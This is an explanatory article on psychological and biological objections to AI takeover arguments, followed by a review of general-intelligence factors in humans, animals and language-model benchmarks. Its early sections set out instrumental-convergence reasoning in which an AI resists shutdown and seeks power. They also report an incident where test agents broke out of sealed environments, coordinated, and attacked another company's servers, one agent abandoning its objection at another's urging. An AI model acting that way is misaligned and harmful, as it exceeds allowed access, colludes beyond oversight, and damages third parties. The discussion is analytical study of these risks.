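# Objections from psychology, neuroscience and biology to intelligence and drives in AI risk arguments

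## What do the critics say, and what are they arguing against?

Some researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that machines more capable than people could one day take control from humans and perhaps wipe them out. This prediction depends on assumptions about what intelligence is and where an agent's wants come from. A number of psychologists, neuroscientists and researchers who study evolution think these assumptions are wrong. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Facebook, made the case briefly in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They write that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation that can help an animal survive,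 as horns, sharp claws and flight can, but on its own it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do."

In this debate, a drive is a standing tendency to seek or avoid something, such as food, safety or rank, whatever the task at hand. Dominance is priority over others that an animal gains by force or threat. A bull may have both horns and a drive to fight other bulls, but the horns don't cause the drive, and a breeder could in principle produce a placid bull with horns.

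### The argument under attack

The argument for takeover begins with a machine that outperforms people. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that artificial superintelligence means an AI better than the best human at every mental task, and that its most likely result is the death of everyone. The argument then supposes that the machine has a goal that differs from what people want, though the goal need not be sinister. Elliot Olds gave LeCun an example in a public thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, in which someone tells a generally intelligent machine to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The machine will resist shutdown because it can't make money while it is off, and it will try to gain power because power would help it make money faster.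 Making money is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Survival and power are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources, options or other agents. If the machine does this better than people can, they may be unable to stop it.

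Zador and LeCun argue against a cruder view. Their examples are HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They write that science fiction has almost made it a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. In the films, the wish to survive seems to arrive with intelligence, whereas in Olds's example it follows from a goal that somebody else supplied and some reasoning about how to reach it. The 2019 article replies to the films' version but not to Olds's, though LeCun and Zador did address his in the online thread, arguing chiefly against the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

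### Intelligence as many abilities

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who studies language and cognition, had already criticized the same fears in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), an extract of which appeared in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker argues that people who believe in a robot takeover commit two fallacies, one of which is treating intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency." In the picture he rejects, animals have a little intelligence, people have more, and a future machine will have more still. Since people have tamed or exterminated less intelligent animals, on this view the machine will do the same to people. It will also use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, over and over, too fast for people to respond, a scenario known by the comic-book name "foom." Pinker's argument against this picture has four premises.

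1. Intelligence has many parts. Pinker calls it "a contraption of gadgets," modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People can find food, win friends and bring up children. A computer may share some human abilities, such as recognising faces, lack others, such as charming a mate, and have some that no person has, such as simulating the climate.
2. The parts do not add up to one quantity. The problems differ and so does the knowledge that each requires, which is why Pinker dismisses as nonsensical the question of when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence."
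3. Knowledge of the world comes slowly. A real thinker has to learn about objects and people one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them. Faster chips do not by themselves speed this up, and even the whole internet is a finite body of data.
4. The prediction of takeover needs a single, unlimited scale. Pinker asserts this more than he argues for it: he says that the fear grows out of the "muzzy" idea of intelligence, and infers that the fear falls with it.

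John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes that owner stupid about others. On this view, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover. Evolution built capable minds by combining many "idiot savants," each with its own speciality, with a way of determining when each one takes charge. The bundle can still grow more capable, so Tooby's law leaves room for a machine with far more specialities than a person has.

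The claim that intelligence has many parts is separate from the claim that it has limits. Someone could accept that abilities are separate and still expect machines to overtake people at each ability that matters for gaining control, such as planning and persuasion. Someone else could believe that intelligence is a single scale and that it tops out soon. The claim about limits is the one that bears on foom, and Pinker supports it with the computer scientist Ramez Naam's point that even if an AI designs a better processor, somebody must still manufacture it in a plant that consumes energy, time, and materials from all over the world. That is a good reason to doubt an overnight explosion, but it gives no reason to think that progress stops near the human level.

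### Drives as a product of evolution

The other fallacy Pinker alleges is "a confusion of intelligence with motivation," and the *Terminator* article makes the same case. The argument relies on natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread because their bearers leave more descendants. It runs as follows, including one premise that the critics mostly leave unstated.

1. Intelligence supplies means and never ends. Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. For Pinker, "being smart is not the same as wanting something."
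2. Animals owe their basic goals to natural selection. Survival and reproduction are instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, which makes them innate drives: the genes build them in, and specific brain circuits carry them. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals to gain rank and rank helped them to reproduce, so human beings find the two together and take the link for a law.
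3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. Nothing else will put such an instinct, or an equivalent of it, into a machine.
5. The goals of a machine are therefore the ones that people give it. In AI, as Zador and LeCun put it, intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it."

They also cite animals, including orangutans and female Asian elephants, that are intelligent but don't form clear hierarchies. Pinker says a designed system "could just as easily" think like the shmoos, fictional creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

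Some critics claim more than others. Pinker's most careful sentence is that no law of complex systems forces intelligent agents to become ruthless conquerors. This means only that a machine *need not* want power, which very few people on the other side would deny. Zador and LeCun ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answer, "It wouldn't." That is a prediction, and it needs more support. The separation of intelligence from goals is not enough, because believers in instrumental convergence accept it too. Olds's stock-market machine starts with no desire for power and comes to seek it by working out what its assignment requires. The prediction therefore depends on the unstated premise that only natural selection could make a machine seek power.

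Pinker's word "designed" only loosely describes how engineers make present-day AI systems. They train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts how a passage of human-written text continues, and a program adjusts the model's internal settings to improve its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and behaviour that earns a reward signal becomes more likely. Developers use this stage to make the model helpful, harmless and good at finishing long tasks.

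Neither stage of training rewards a model for staying alive or leaving offspring, which supports the critics. But programmers don't write such a model's goals into it directly. The first stage uses text by people who had every human drive, and the second strengthens whatever tendencies earn reward. Psychologists recognise learned drives as well as innate ones. An animal acquires a learned drive during its life because the object of that drive led to reward. Zador and LeCun did not ask whether training can leave a machine with something similar when they wrote in 2019, when few people outside the field had used a language model.

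### From the Edge essays to 2026

Both objections were in print before language models became important. In January 2015 the website Edge published answers from nearly 200 writers and scientists to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" The prompt, partly reproduced in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. In *What do psychologists think about machines that think?*, a report for the British Psychological Society, Rhodes (2015) listed "flawed notions of a robot-ruled dystopia" among the themes of the psychologists' replies.

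Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Despots and serial killers, he wrote, come from a history of natural selection on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He thought it telling that so few prophets imagine an AI that develops "along female lines," able to solve problems and uninterested in conquest. Tooby agreed that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines, but his reassurance covered only the AIs of 2015. He described animals as motivated intelligences capable of taking action, whereas those AIs had only trivial motives and could do only a few things, such as run a refinery. People could turn them into motivated, acting intelligences, and Tooby thought that this "would be insane." In the same collection, the computer scientist Hillis (2015)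 took the opposite view in *I Think, Therefore AI*, predicting that thinking machines would be ambitious and "hungry for power," as people are.

The critics' arguments do not always match their professions. Pinker and Tooby draw on psychology to object that intelligence is many things. This objection does not appear in the *Terminator* article, though LeCun came near it in the 2019 thread when he remarked that specialised machines always beat general ones. All four men make the objection about drives, and LeCun, the only computer scientist among them, uses material from biology to make it. He had earlier told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger, reproduction and self-preservation, because nobody would build those in.

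In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker repeated both of his points and added a third, that the AI of the time was nowhere near general intelligence and succeeded only at tasks that needed no step-by-step or abstract reasoning. That observation is now out of date, as is his 2018 remark that he knew of no project to build a general AI. In 2022 he debated the prospects of language models in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls there that Pinker's side was more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3 than by its abilities.

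In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction through AI at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He granted that the dangers of AI are real but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous." He also restated his objection about intelligence in a milder form, saying that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and the expectation that the trend will pass the human level. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, he wrote, while an OpenAI model just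 beyond GPT-6 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The reply counts strongly against Pinker's record as a forecaster, but less against his claim that intelligence has many parts, since a machine can improve in all of them at once.

Pinker has not changed his position. He returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay that opens with a scenario co-written by Alexander in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Tooby died in 2023. LeCun stated his view most plainly in 2019, when he said that autonomous machines will be far easier to control than people or organisations because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

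Zador's position has shifted the most. *What AI can learn from hunger*, his October 2026 article in The Transmitter, starts from an incident that July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly sealed environments. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had prompted them to do it. One agent objected in writing to "unauthorized real infrastructure harm," then dropped the objection when another agent urged it on. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were doing harm and did not care. He deliberately uses both words in a minimal sense. An agent *knows* that an action does harm when its internal states carry that information, and it *cares* when the information alters its behaviour.

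In 2019 Zador and LeCun saw little reason to worry about AI because it lacks animal instincts, and they promised that even in the worst case the robots would "remain under our command." Zador still treats intelligence and drives as separate, but he now thinks AI could use something it lacks and the brain has, a small set of drives, such as hunger, that keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

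## Is human intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker's picture of the mind as a set of separate gadgets has to fit a fact psychologists have known for more than a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at picturing a rotated shape and good at repeating digits backwards. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, the *positive manifold*. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly.

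The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' rankings in four subjects at a preparatory school. He also tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. He limited the pitch test to boys who took music lessons, because practice improves pitch discrimination. His correlations were as follows.

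| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they follow a rough rule. Classics correlates with French 1.24 times as strongly as mathematics does. The ratio is 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch. We should expect a constant ratio if each score were a mixture of one shared ability and something peculiar to the subject, because each correlation would then be the product of two numbers, each measuring how much one of the subjects depends on the shared ability. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)." Psychologists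 now call the statistical version of this the general factor, or *g*. It is the single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different mental tests.

### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a large group of people take three tests, and each test correlates 0.5 with each of the others. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this total as possible. That sum is the first principal component, and the variance it captures is its eigenvalue.

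The correlations form a table with the rows (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), where each 1 is a test's correlation with itself. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, so the first component weights the tests equally. Multiplying each row by the weights (1, 1, 1) and adding up gives 2, which is double the original weight. This factor of 2 is the eigenvalue, so the first component captures 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each and account for the rest.

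The percentage of variance explained by the first principal component depends partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate *r* with one another, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, so ten tests that correlate 0.5 would give 5.5 out of a total variance of 10, or 55%. Factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each, would give 50% whatever the number of tests.

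The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the same procedure to AI models' benchmark scores. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, puts the typical figure at about a third. Even on the higher estimates, much of the variation in people's scores lies outside g.

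### The same numbers without a single cause

Shalizi shows why it is a mistake to read the 67% in the example as the size of some real thing in the head. Whenever all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test loads positively, whatever produced the correlations. He generated random positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times, and the leading factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he analysed ten attributes of car models, the leading factor was roughly a car's size, which rose with price, weight and horsepower and fell with fuel economy. That factor is a useful summary of the cars, but it is not a physical part of any of them.

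The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that mental tests can appear to share a general factor when none exists. If someone throws a set of dice, then rethrows half of them and leaves the rest, the two totals will correlate 0.5 over many repetitions because they share half their dice. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) treated each total as a mental test. He designed ten tests out of 145 independent elements, none of which entered more than five tests, and he and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for 36 imaginary boys. Spearman counted a value near 1 on his check for a general factor as proof that one existed. Thomson's dice gave an average of 1.04, even though no element was common to all ten tests.

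Thomson later developed this into a theory in which the mind contains many small elements and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each varying independently in quality from person to person, and every test uses a random half. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 elements, so their expected correlation is 250 divided by 500, or 0.5. Three such tests reproduce the earlier table exactly, with the same eigenvalue of 2 and the same 67%, although the scores now have a thousand independent causes instead of one.

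Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's. If two tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the elements, their expected correlation is the square root of *pq*, which has the same form as the correlation that a single general factor would produce. On this view, an element that can contribute to any test is a small piece of general ability. The algebra is correct, but it leaves open whether the brain has one resource that varies between people or thousands that vary separately. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, agree that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, but add that they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Thomson himself wrote that his dice had not shown general ability to be a fiction, and that its existence remained an open question.

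Other kinds of evidence do bear on Thomson's theory. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, and that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which ought to share many elements, correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave the others intact, whereas the theory predicts general impairment.

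Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, review these objections and offer a different explanation, *mutualism*. In their analogy, lakes with cleaner water also have more plants and more kinds of fish. A factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality, but that factor might arise only because the parts of a lake improve one another. Mental abilities may also improve one another as a child grows up. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient.

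In the model, each ability grows towards its own ceiling, which the other abilities raise. If two abilities, *x* and *y*, start with ceilings *K* and *L*, and each raises the other's ceiling by half its own level, growth stops when *x* = *K* + 0.5*y* and *y* = *L* + 0.5*x*. Solving these gives *x* = (*K* + 0.5*L*)/0.75 and *y* = (*L* + 0.5*K*)/0.75. Each adult ability depends on both *K* and *L*, so the abilities correlate across people even if *K* and *L* don't. If *K* and *L* are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 0.8.

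Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, propose *process overlap theory*, which resembles Thomson's. It identifies the elements that tests share most as executive processes, such as keeping attention on a task and holding a goal in mind while doing something else. Verbal tests need verbal skills and spatial tests need spatial ones, but nearly all of them need some executive processes, which therefore act as a bottleneck. A person who can't stay focused will fail both kinds of test, while the scores of people with strong executive processes depend more on specialised skills. This would explain why tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, and why a person's worst performance on a task predicts g better than their best.

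Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that summarizes income, education and similar measures but does not cause them. The comparison illustrates the difference between psychometric g, a summary of correlations, which almost no one disputes, and psychological g, a capacity that supposedly causes those correlations. Researchers have proposed processing speed, brain size and working memory as the cause, and all three are related to g, but none has been generally accepted. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to process overlap theory, contests the index view, suggesting that g may be an index at the biological level but is probably a real trait at the psychological level.

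### Other maps of ability

Spearman's original theory, that each test measures one general ability plus a skill specific to that test, did not last. Even in 1904 he found that two Latin exercises shared something with each other that they did not share with two French ones. In larger data sets, similar tests correlate with one another more strongly than a single general factor can explain. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone therefore divided intelligence into a handful of primary abilities, among them verbal comprehension, number, spatial thinking, memory and reasoning. But these abilities also correlate with one another, and psychologists can extract a general factor from those correlations.

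The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model puts a general factor, g, at the top, followed by broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned), and then many narrow skills. It is based largely on John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the model as a widely accepted consensus.

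One well-known theory denies that intelligence is a single quantity. In 1983 Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal. He later added an eighth, naturalistic. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. Most of the cognitive tests, including those of linguistic, logical and spatial ability, correlated with one another and loaded substantially on a general factor. Tests of bodily skill depended on that factor much less. Gardner's supporters can reply that such tests don't measure the intelligences he meant, but then they need some other way to show that those intelligences are independent.

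Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory of 1985 distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence. Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's data in 2003 and found that scores on the three correlated with one another and with g far more than the theory implied. Sternberg's group reported in 2006 that adding tests of creative and practical skill to admission tests and school grades improved predictions of American students' first-year college grades. That is a reason to use such tests, but it doesn't show that creative and practical skill are separate intelligences.

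The strongest practical argument for g is also about prediction. Ian Deary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and overall results in national examinations at 16, among more than 70,000 English children. The correlation with job performance is weaker, and its size is disputed. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 paper estimated it at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimate to 0.31, which would mean that general ability accounts for about a tenth of the variance in performance. Burkart and colleagues report that g predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. These findings don't settle what g is, because an index such as socioeconomic status can also predict well.

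### People, species and machines

Whatever its cause, g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone gained twenty points on every test, humanity would be more capable, but the correlations between tests would not change and g would account for the same share of the variance. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no variation for g to describe, though people could still reason, plan and talk. The 40 to 60% of variance that g explains therefore does not measure how general a human mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls g "populational," meaning that it is a feature of the sample tested and not of any one agent.

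A person's score on g is a weighted sum of test scores, and the weights come from correlations among people. The same abilities may not go together in octopuses or computers. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no vocabulary, so correlations among people can't be used to place it on a human scale.

Comparing the intelligence of different species raises a similar problem. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, quoted in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, moles, bats and gibbons on a single scale of how well they move. A biologist can still compare their speed or endurance. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends the same approach to minds, comparing specific, measurable capacities instead of overall intelligence.

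### A general factor in other animals

Researchers can also look for g within a species by giving many individuals the same set of tasks. They have reported it in mice, dogs, some birds and several primates. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that in recent studies it accounted for 30 to 60% of the variation in performance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since looked for it in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They add that a statistical factor needs further validation before anyone equates it with reasoning and flexible behaviour, and that this validation has gone further in rodents than in primates or birds.

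Some critics think the whole inference is mistaken. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait," and argue that nothing about how minds evolved follows from it. Shalizi's random correlations lend this objection some support. Another worry is that many tasks for animals reward learning which cue leads to food, so an animal that is quick at this one kind of learning will do well across the whole battery. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* also raises doubts about the measurements, since it is often unclear whether the same animals would perform the same way if tested again. The animal evidence makes it plausible that general abilities are older than humans, but it is weaker than the human evidence and leaves the same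 causal question open.

### What is left of Pinker's gadgets

Pinker's claim that intelligence has many parts is compatible with the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. Models based on Thomson's elements, mutualism and process overlap all produce a general factor in a mind with many parts, and g leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. Pinker's claim that the parts do not add up to one quantity is harder to defend for people, because their scores add up to an index that predicts examination results well and job performance to some extent. The claim is easier to defend for machines, because human g provides no scale for identifying when an AI passes "human-level intelligence." Whether a forecast of AI takeover needs such a scale is a separate question.

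The evidence weighs most against a stricter version of his picture, in which each gadget works only on the kind of problem for which it evolved. Burkart and colleagues point out that such a mind would have almost no room for learning or flexibility. Their example is a digging wasp that measures a hole for its larva and the prey it will store there. If something interrupts the wasp, it has to start the whole sequence again. They propose instead that minds mix two kinds of module. Some develop automatically with fixed content, while others are skills that an animal or person learns slowly, using general abilities, until they become automatic.

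Reading is a good human example of a learned module. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a module for reading, yet practised readers recognise words as effortlessly as faces. Pinker allows for this kind of learning when he says that a thinker must come to know the world one domain at a time. But once a mind can build new modules, the ones it started with no longer determine the range of problems it can solve.

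## Do AI systems have a general intelligence factor?

Correlations between people's test scores can't place a machine on a human scale, but researchers can run the same analysis on machines alone. They use language models instead of people and benchmarks instead of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, such as a thousand school mathematics problems. The researchers calculate how strongly the models' scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate. If models that do better on one benchmark, such as coding, also tend to do better on others, such as history, the correlations are positive and a general factor will summarise them, whether or not that factor has a single cause.

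Krakauer describes three differences between models and human test-takers that make this comparison risky. Developers release models in sequence and design each one to beat the last, so later models are better than earlier ones at everything. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism. Developers also know the benchmarks in advance and try to raise their models' scores on them.

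Differences in release date can make unrelated skills look strongly correlated. Suppose that coding and history are unrelated skills, and that four models from 2023 score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30) on benchmarks of the two. Four models from 2025 have the same scores plus 50 points on each benchmark. The correlation is zero within each group, but across all eight models it is 0.96, and the first principal component captures 98% of the variance. This happens only because developers improved both skills between 2023 and 2025.

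### The size of the factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were near copies of one another, so they removed the most similar ones, partly by comparing names and sizes, and kept 591. They scored each model on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Beneath it they found one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading, instead of the four they had expected based on the broad abilities in human test data.

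Test scores correlate more strongly in models than in people partly because software doesn't get tired, so a model can answer thousands of questions. Longer tests give steadier scores, which correlate more strongly. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The set of tests was also narrow, with no spatial tests and three knowledge scores that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so those three measured nearly the same thing. Ilić and Gignac therefore declined to call their factor general intelligence, and left open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise gained in training.

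Larger models scored higher on the factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model. Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. That is still about as strong as the correlation between human tests. Kearns also split the dominant factor into three large ones and concluded that the single factor was an illusion. But Kearns got nearly the same three factors from a calculation that left size out and only rescaled the scores, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. Size may also be one of the reasons a model is more capable, and finding a cause of an ability doesn't show that the ability is unreal.

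Krakauer's analysis corrects for release dates. It covers 19 models with scores on all five of its benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variance in the original scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still captured 77%. The same correction would reduce the correlation in the invented example to zero, so release order can't explain the whole factor. But the correction doesn't remove differences in developers' budgets, and a richer developer can improve more skills at once than a poorer one releasing a model on the same date.

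Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened. He sorted the models by period and repeated the analysis within each one, using four benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Variance captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the factor weakened because developers stopped building models the same way, with some making models that reason at length before answering and others specialising in code. The last row provides too little evidence to support this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component captured at least 64% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty, and chance has an even larger effect with four models. The best models had also nearly reached the maximum score on some benchmarks,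 which leaves little variation and can weaken correlations even if nobody specialises.

Krakauer finds a second sign of specialisation by subtracting the general component from each model's scores. Most of the remaining correlations are negative, and he infers that models gain skill in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general score, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. The remaining correlations will therefore average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The correlations he finds after removing the effect of release date are better evidence for narrower abilities. School mathematics correlates at 0.90 with coding, and competition mathematics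 at 0.86 with graduate-level science, but school mathematics correlates at only 0.47 with the science questions.

Larger samples also point to one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?*, an August 2026 analysis of leading models, found that the first component accounted for 79.4%.

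### One ability, or many that improve together

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks, and a model scores higher by doing better on harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the index's designers, concedes that one number can't fully describe a model but finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well.

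Greg Burnham tested the assumption behind the index with a principal component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. That share is smaller than in the other studies, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include games, vision and tasks that involve operating a computer. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

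Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. AI has at times resembled each. AlphaGo could beat any person at the board game Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained to predict internet text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

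Burnham thinks the second component slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that the pattern persisted in later models, although the mathematics gap may be narrowing. Burnham considers developers' spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if general improvement made models better at those industries' tasks anyway. But developers might buy the material and still find that the training carries over to other tasks.

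He proposes a test that would separate the two worlds better. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and check whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent one. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. The choice of benchmarks may also be biased, since those on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

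Haznitrama and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this test. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people, which involve completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks, which supports the deep explanation. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are a small sample, and all three tests are famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

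An experiment could provide better evidence than any comparison of finished models. A developer could train one copy of a model further on a single field, such as law, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on unrelated tasks. Gains across many of these tasks would support the deep explanation, while gains only within that field would support the contingent one.

### Easy questions that the best models miss

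*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, grouped the questions into families of four close variants, tested 18 models, and made about a fifth of the questions public.

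The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. They scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra time to reason helped much less there than on text.

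Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. The exam therefore shows that such failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use. Even on questions chosen to be hard for AI, the best models missed only 2 to 4% on a single try.

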